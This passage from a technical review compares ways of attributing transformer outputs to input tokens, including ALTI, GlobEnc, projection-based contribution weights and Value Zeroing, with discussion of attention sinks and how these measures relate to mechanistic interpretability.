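Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI with two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the predicted class falls after removing the highest-ranked tokens, averaged over several shares of removed tokens up to 50%. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highest-ranked tokens remain. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table shows results for BERT on SST-2 and on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews.

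| Method | SST-2, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDB, compr. | IMDB, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

ALTI came first or tied for first on all four datasets with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. It did not keep this lead on MNLI and QNLI in the DecompX tests, where it barely beat GlobEnc and lost to both gradient methods.

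Most of the gain for BERT came from replacing length with distance. On SST-2, rollout with plain norms reached a comprehensiveness of 0.134, ALTI with Euclidean distances reached 0.300, and ALTI with L1 distances reached 0.317, so the outlier dimensions mattered little in BERT. They mattered more in RoBERTa, where the three figures were 0.168, 0.230 and 0.269. The comparison does not isolate the effect of direction, though, because ALTI also introduced the cut-off at zero, which may account for some of the gain.

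ALTI's rankings also agreed more closely than gradient-based ones across ten BERT models trained from different random seeds. Such agreement is desirable when the models make nearly the same predictions, but a method that didn't use the model at all would produce identical rankings for all ten.

GlobEnc's correlation with gradients had fallen sharply without the second layer normalization, but adding this step to ALTI made almost no difference. GlobEnc may therefore have needed it only because it measures length. A Euclidean norm squares each component, which gives extra weight to the outlier dimensions that Modarressi and colleagues suspected of causing the drop. But ALTI with Euclidean distances also squares components, and it did well without the second normalization, so squaring cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing each vector with the output may matter more, although Ferrando and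 colleagues did not test this separately.

GlobEnc may also depend less on the second normalization than the correlations suggest. Adding that step raised the norms' comprehensiveness score only from 0.134 to 0.174 for BERT on SST-2. It lowered the score from 0.273 to 0.251 on subject-verb agreement, where the model predicts whether a masked verb is singular or plural.

### Projection onto the output

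In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone proposed a measure that keeps the sign of a contribution. They project each weighted vector onto the attention output o, which means measuring how far it reaches in the output's direction, and divide by the output's length:

cⱼ = ⟨o, αⱼf(xⱼ)⟩ / ‖o‖² = αⱼ · (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, f(xⱼ)),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The first two factors together are Kobayashi's norm relative to the length of the output, and the cosine is new. Because the weighted vectors add up to o, the scores add up to exactly 1. A negative score means that the token opposes the output. In layers with several heads, the measure projects onto the heads' combined output. It covers attention alone, without the residual connection, and one layer at a time.

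| Token | Norm | ALTI | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | −0.49 |

The norms rank the tokens B, C, A. Projection gives A and B about equal positive contributions and C a negative one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticize ALTI because a distance does not distinguish support from opposition. Here, B and C both score zero under ALTI, although their contributions have opposite signs under projection. They also object that ALTI's scores are not shares of any quantity in the output.

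Projection can also mislead, because later parts of the model may depend on a direction other than the output's. If a class score were the dot product of this output with (1, 2), A would contribute 0.35 to it and B 1.2, although their projections are nearly equal.

### Token removal in current models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B: attention weights, weights times norms, the same product divided by the length of the output, and the absolute value of the projection. They removed tokens by setting the tokens' transformed vectors to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. The texts were mathematical word problems and educational web pages.

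Ranking tokens by norms worked better than ranking them by raw weights, and ranking by projection worked better still, whether the tests removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens. The cosine brought the largest improvement, while dividing by the output's length added little. The example suggests that the cosine helps because these tests remove many tokens at once. A ranking by norms can select vectors that cancel, such as B and C, and removing both hardly changes the output.

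The study did not include ALTI's distance among its four measures, so it does not show whether projection is better than ALTI. It also does not test whether the sign is useful, because taking absolute values makes a strongly opposing token count as important.

The main test also excluded attention sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, the models collapsed as soon as the tokens with the highest attention weights were removed, but deteriorated gradually when tokens were removed in order of their projection scores. They see this as a fault of attention weights, which rank meaningless tokens as the most important. But under comprehensiveness, a larger loss means a better ranking, so excluding the sinks favored projection. The models evidently depend on these tokens, even if they contribute little to the direction of the output.

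The table from a second analysis shows how much of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's contribution weights each product of factors explains.

| Factors | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × relative norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

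For tokens after the first, adding the cosine to the weight helps much more than adding the norm. Over all tokens, adding the norm helps more, probably because it corrects for the heavy attention to the first token. But the analysis regresses a measure on its own factors, so all three together would explain everything by construction. It shows which factors vary but doesn't test whether the measure is faithful.

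The norm's small role among ordinary tokens fits a finding that Mudarisov and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, from February 2026. Within a head, value vectors other than the sink's have nearly the same length. In most heads, the standard deviation was only 2% to 3% of the mean. Kobayashi and colleagues had found 22% in BERT, although they measured the vectors after the output matrix and included special tokens. If lengths are this uniform, multiplying by the norm hardly changes how ordinary tokens rank within a head. It can still correct for the sink and for differences between heads, which may be why norms did better than weights in the removal tests even without sinks.

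### Sinks that oppose other tokens

The no-op reading relies on the sink's vector being short, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that its direction also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' vectors, which have a similarity of about 0.2 with one another.

Because of this opposition, a head's output can be shortest when the sink receives less than all of the attention. Suppose ordinary vectors have length 1 and the sink's vector has length 0.2. With the similarities just given, an even average of many ordinary vectors has a length of about 0.45. A head that puts all its attention on the sink has an output of length 0.20. If it puts 75% on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over the ordinary tokens, the two parts partly cancel and the output's length falls to 0.14. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed the same effect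 in Llama. In their view, this is how the sink suppresses weakly attended tokens.

To test whether the model relies on the sink's vector, they shrank it step by step in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily. This rules out the simplest no-op reading, in which the sink's vector is too short to make a difference. The result is still consistent with the idea that the sink helps a head add little, because when some attention goes to other tokens, a short opposing vector reduces the head's output more than a zero vector would. That idea also fits tests by Fu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, where zeroing the first token's value vector did harm only in heads without a strong sink.

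Heavy attention to a sink also does not mean that a head is dispensable. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes text, audio and video. In one part of a hallucination test, removing a head with a sink score of 0.78 lowered the result by 3.4%, while removing another with a score of 0.76 raised it by 0.9%. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's short vector carries useful information that acts as a shared bias on all tokens. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because removing a head also removes what it takes from every other token.

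Some sinks have value vectors of normal length or longer. In the image model DINOv2, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found one group of sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, mostly in early and middle layers, and another group in deeper layers with vectors of normal length. Setting the short vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but zeroing the normal-length ones did change them, since these sinks pass the same information to many tokens. The two groups look alike in attention maps, but the norm helps to tell them apart. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, where a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

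The clearest support for the original no-op reading comes from diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. In these models, the sink moves from step to step instead of staying on the first token. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured an average value norm of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in the model LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. They also trained models with an extra token that attends only to itself but is visible to all others. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the commonsense test HellaSwag rose from 35.2% to 48.9%. In one with 1.5 billion, it rose only from 59.5% to 61.3%, and a few other benchmarks showed no gain.

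Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the smaller model in which the extra token's value vector was zero in every layer. It scored 48.8% on HellaSwag and did about as well as the first version on four other benchmarks. A zero vector cannot oppose any other vector, so a model trained with such a sink does not need the opposition found in Llama. Llama's perplexity may have risen because the model had learned to rely on that opposition, not because every transformer needs it.

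## Value Zeroing and the relation to mechanistic interpretability

GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX all divide up an output that the model has already computed. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which instead measures what a token contributes by removing that contribution and seeing how the output changes.

### Removing one value vector

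Value Zeroing works on one layer at a time. To measure how much token j contributes to token i:

1. Run the layer normally and keep token i's output vector.
2. Run it again on the same input, but set token j's value vector to zero in every head.
3. Leave all queries and keys as they were, so that the attention weights stay the same.
4. Let the rest of the layer run as usual, including the residual connection, both layer normalizations and the feed-forward network.
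5. Take the cosine distance between the two output vectors, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

Repeating this for every j takes one extra pass through the layer per token and gives a token-to-token matrix. Deleting token j from the layer's input would be simpler, but it would also change j's key and therefore the attention weights, so the result would mix two effects.

Value Zeroing keeps Kobayashi's premise that a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, but it does not use his decomposition or norm. It sets the token's value vector to zero, reruns the layer, and measures how much the direction of the layer's output changes. The two measures are still closely related, because removing a token's weighted vector shifts the attention sum by a distance equal to Kobayashi's norm. Rerunning the layer avoids approximating the feed-forward network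 and lets layer normalization use the standard deviation of the changed vector.

The table shows the results of applying the method to the three-token example, first to the attention sum alone and then to that sum plus A's old vector, (1, 0), which a residual connection adds. The example has no layer normalization or feed-forward network, so it covers only part of what Value Zeroing measures.

| Token | Norm | Distance, attention sum only | Distance, with residual |
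|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.093 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.037 |

For the attention sum, the ranking is B, A, C, which differs from the rankings by norm, ALTI and projection. Removing B turns the output from slightly upward to downward, while removing C only makes it point further up. With the residual connection, A drops to last place because cosine distance ignores length. The old vector already points along the first dimension, so removing A's contribution shortens the output but hardly turns it. The choice of distance mattered little in BERT, where Mohebbi and colleagues found the same pattern with Euclidean distance and with a distance based on rank correlation.

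### Three tests on grammatical agreement

Mohebbi and colleagues wanted a task where they knew beforehand which word the model had to use. They took 4,276 examples from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in grammaticality, and kept half for testing. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they masked "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures" determines the right choice, so a good score should attribute a large share of the mask token's vector to this cue word. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, and in 99% after fine-tuning on the other half.

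In the first test, Value Zeroing gave cue words a larger share than any other context-mixing score did in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Kobayashi's 2020 norms did much better than the weights, but his 2021 version, which includes the residual connection and layer normalization, made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue. The setup probably explains part of this, because the 2021 scores include what the mask token keeps of its own old vector, which makes up most of the total and leaves little for any other word.

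The second test compared the cue word's share in each layer with how easily a small classifier could predict whether the cue was singular or plural from the mask token's vector. The third test replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell. For this test, Mohebbi and colleagues combined the layers with rollout. The table gives rank correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning. In the classifier test, GlobEnc and ALTI appear without rollout.

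| Score | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Replacement, before | Replacement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms, with residual and first layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
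| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing ranked first in every column, but the classifier test is weak evidence. It compares only 12 layers, and the classifier's success rises steadily with depth because later layers keep what earlier ones have collected. Any score that also rose with depth would correlate well with the classifier's success, whether or not it was faithful. Gradient-based scores, which are highest in the early layers, had correlations as low as −1.00. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that gradients are unsuitable for single layers, but the downward trend in these scores would alone produce such negative correlations.

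The replacement test is closer to faithfulness, since it measures an effect on the prediction. Even on this test, Value Zeroing's correlation was only 0.26 to 0.31. Plain norms were about level with ALTI and did better than every version that included the residual. In the GlobEnc study, however, including the measured residual greatly improved the norms' agreement with gradients. The two studies use different tasks, analyze different tokens and compare the scores with different measures, so whether including the residual helps seems to depend on the test.

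### Disputes over the residual and rollout

Mohebbi and colleagues also criticized Kobayashi's context-mixing ratio, which is below 20% in BERT-base. The ratio counts the whole residual vector as the token's own information, although after the first layer that vector already contains context from other tokens. In their view, the residual therefore dominates the ratio and makes BERT seem to mix context less than it does.

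The objection is correct if one reads the ratio as showing where the information in a vector originally came from. Kobayashi's ratio, however, describes how much one layer brings in from other positions, so it makes sense to compare the new material with the old vector. Value Zeroing does not measure this, because it never removes the residual. In the example, adding A's old vector reduces B's distance from 0.80 to 0.093. But Mohebbi and colleagues divide each token's scores by their sum, after which B's share rises from 56% to 71%. The normalized scores show how the effect of attention divides among tokens, but no longer how large the effect is.

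A second dispute concerns whole-model scores. Modarressi and colleagues objected that Value Zeroing, like GlobEnc and ALTI, relies on rollout to combine layers. They also tested it on RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and for whether one sentence follows from another. They masked the tokens it ranked highest, and it performed poorly. They concede that the different setup may have contributed to this result, since Mohebbi and colleagues had tested masked words in agreement sentences.

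Their main explanation is that the replacement test was too simple. It removes one token at a time, so it can miss the importance of tokens that support the same prediction. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may leave the predicted sentiment unchanged, so both seem unimportant. This is a serious problem for film reviews but a small one for agreement sentences, where a single word decides the answer by design. Value Zeroing could have the same weakness because it also removes one token at a time. The evidence for Value Zeroing is better for single layers than for whole models, and neither group compared it with DecompX on agreement sentences.

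### Speech and competing cues

After introducing Value Zeroing, Mohebbi, Chrupała and their two colleagues applied it to speech recognition in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023). In French, *livre* and *livres* ("book" and "books") sound the same, so a system has to use another word, such as the article, to choose the spelling. The researchers analyzed 1,000 recordings containing such homophones. Speech models treat short audio frames as tokens, and a spoken word covers about 19 of them, so the researchers set the value vectors of all the word's frames to zero.

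In XLSR-53, which has only an encoder, the article contributed most to the ambiguous word in the middle layers. In OpenAI's Whisper, which has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text, the contribution came mainly from the article the decoder had already written. Changing the input confirmed this: silencing the article in the audio hardly affected Whisper's confidence in the correct spelling, but blanking it out in the written text lowered that confidence considerably. In the encoder-only models, silencing the article in the audio was enough to lower it. Value Zeroing and Kobayashi's norms largely agreed in this study, while raw attention weights were nearly uniform. The norms take much less computation and would have led to mostly the same conclusions about which layers and modules use a cue.

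In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) analysed BERT and GPT-2 on short biographies in which several cues (names, nouns such as "actress" and earlier pronouns) show whether the next pronoun should be "he" or "she". Value Zeroing indicated that BERT drew mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Norms gave the same result for BERT, but the researchers had no implementation of them for GPT-2.

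They then tested whether the models used these cues for their predictions. They ran each model on a copy of the text in which all the cues had the opposite gender, and saved the value vectors. Then they ran the model on the original text, replacing one value vector at a time with its saved counterpart, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The results mostly matched those of Value Zeroing. The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, a first name and a last name, where the last name contributed more to the vector but replacing the first name's value vector had the larger effect on the prediction. A last name does not indicate gender, so swapping it for another could hardly change the pronoun. A token can therefore contribute a lot to a vector without affecting the prediction.

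### The connection to mechanistic interpretability

Activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run, is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to reverse-engineer a model's computation, break it into parts that people can understand, and test the resulting account by intervening on those parts. Many studies look for circuits, which are small groups of components that together carry out a task. Amirzadeh and colleagues describe this work and the measurement of context mixing as two separate lines of research. The two overlap, since Value Zeroing is also an intervention, although it measures the change in a vector rather than in a prediction.

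The two lines also share their algebra. Kobayashi's transformed vector multiplies out to

f(x) = xW_VW_O + b_VW_O.

The product W_VW_O is central to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021). The paper writes it as W_OV and treats it separately from the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. Kobayashi's weighted vector αf(x) is divided the same way, with α computed from the query and key matrices and f(x) from the value and output matrices. The vector f(x) differs slightly from the product W_OV applied to x because it includes a bias term, b_VW_O. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head adds this constant to its output wherever it attends, as the derivation by Modarressi and colleagues shows. Kobayashi's norm still counts a share of it toward each token.

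Norm-based analysis reduces αf(x) to its length, whereas researchers who study circuits also examine how the matrix transforms particular directions, since later layers may use only some of those directions.

How much a token contributes, what it contributes and whether later layers use it therefore require different evidence. For example, a model may read a biography that introduces someone as an actor and later have to predict "his". The norm of the vector that attention passes from "actor" to the position before the pronoun measures the size of the contribution, but not whether it carries the person's gender, profession or something else. A classifier trained on such vectors can show that they contain information about gender, but the model may not use this information to predict the pronoun. Replacing the vector with one from "actress" and checking whether the prediction changes tests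 this directly. DecompX partly addresses the question without an intervention by tracing each token's contribution to the class scores, but it treats the attention weights as fixed.

### Norm-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of current language models use norm-based scores to compare models, save memory and select components for further tests. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* uses Kobayashi's 2021 method and ALTI as baselines. Both methods were derived for BERT-type models, so the researchers derived versions for models in which each token attends only to earlier ones. They trained an image classifier to recognize a text from the token-to-token maps that several models produce for it, then tested the classifier on maps from a model not used in training.

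With Qwen2-1.5B as the new model, the classifier identified 18.5% of the texts from Kobayashi's scores, 22.6% from ALTI's and 27.9% from rollout. It identified 52.6% from plain attention weights averaged over the layers. The researchers suggest that norm-based scores reflect more of each model's peculiarities. This does not make the scores less faithful, because two models may actually process the same text differently.

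*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compares 67 models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. They multiply each attention weight by the norm of the vector that the head adds, which is Kobayashi's formula for a single head, though they do not cite him. They then average over all positions that attend to a token and sum over heads to get one score per token. On 850 documents, a model's scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.867 with the average of the other models, compared with 0.015 when the average came from a different document. Without the norms, the correlation was 0.861, so the norms contribute almost nothing to this agreement.

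The norms made more difference in a comparison with the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in each input token changes each output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, including the norms raised the mean rank correlation from 0.534 to 0.635. Maiorca and colleagues use the same algebra to explain the connection. If the attention weights stay fixed, the derivative of a head's output with respect to token j's vector is αW_OV. Applying this matrix to token j's vector and taking the length of the result gives the norm of the weighted vector, apart from the bias.

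Their score adds up the norms of different heads, whereas the Jacobian contains the sum of the heads' matrices, in which opposite effects can cancel. The researchers measured this cancellation in four trained models and found that the norm of the summed matrices was at most 17% below the value expected if the heads acted at right angles to one another. This result doesn't address ALTI's objection to norms, which is based on cancellation between tokens rather than between heads. The Jacobian also measures sensitivity, so the higher correlation shows that norms help to predict the effect of small changes, not that they divide an output correctly.

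Maiorca and colleagues also used a related score to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text, and the score determines how much of this store to keep for each head. With the store reduced to an eighth, Qwen3-8B scored 91.8 on RULER, a test of long-text processing, compared with 95.4 with the full store. A method that ranked tokens in the same way but divided the memory differently scored 72.8. The good result depended on measuring attention while the model repeated a text, and the method did worse than the alternative when the researchers measured attention during ordinary reading. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the norms.

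Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, combined norms with an intervention. They looked for components that respond to how story-like a text is. Citing Kobayashi's 2020 paper, they measured an attention head's activity by the norm of its output. They used activations to measure feed-forward neurons and features, which are patterns that a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, finds in the model's vectors. They then switched off the components whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the texts' story ratings.

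If the selected components matter for stories in particular, switching them off should increase prediction error more on story-like texts than on others. The table shows the correlation between this increase and people's story ratings on 394 texts.

| Model | Heads | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

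The heads had by far the weakest effects. The comparison is uneven, since only 2 heads in GPT-2 passed the threshold, compared with 2,534 neurons, and Liu and colleagues warn that their procedure may favor some types of component. But the result also fits the limits of norms. A head's output may have a larger norm on stories because the head responds to something common in stories, such as past-tense verbs or names, even if the model depends on that output no more for stories than for other texts.
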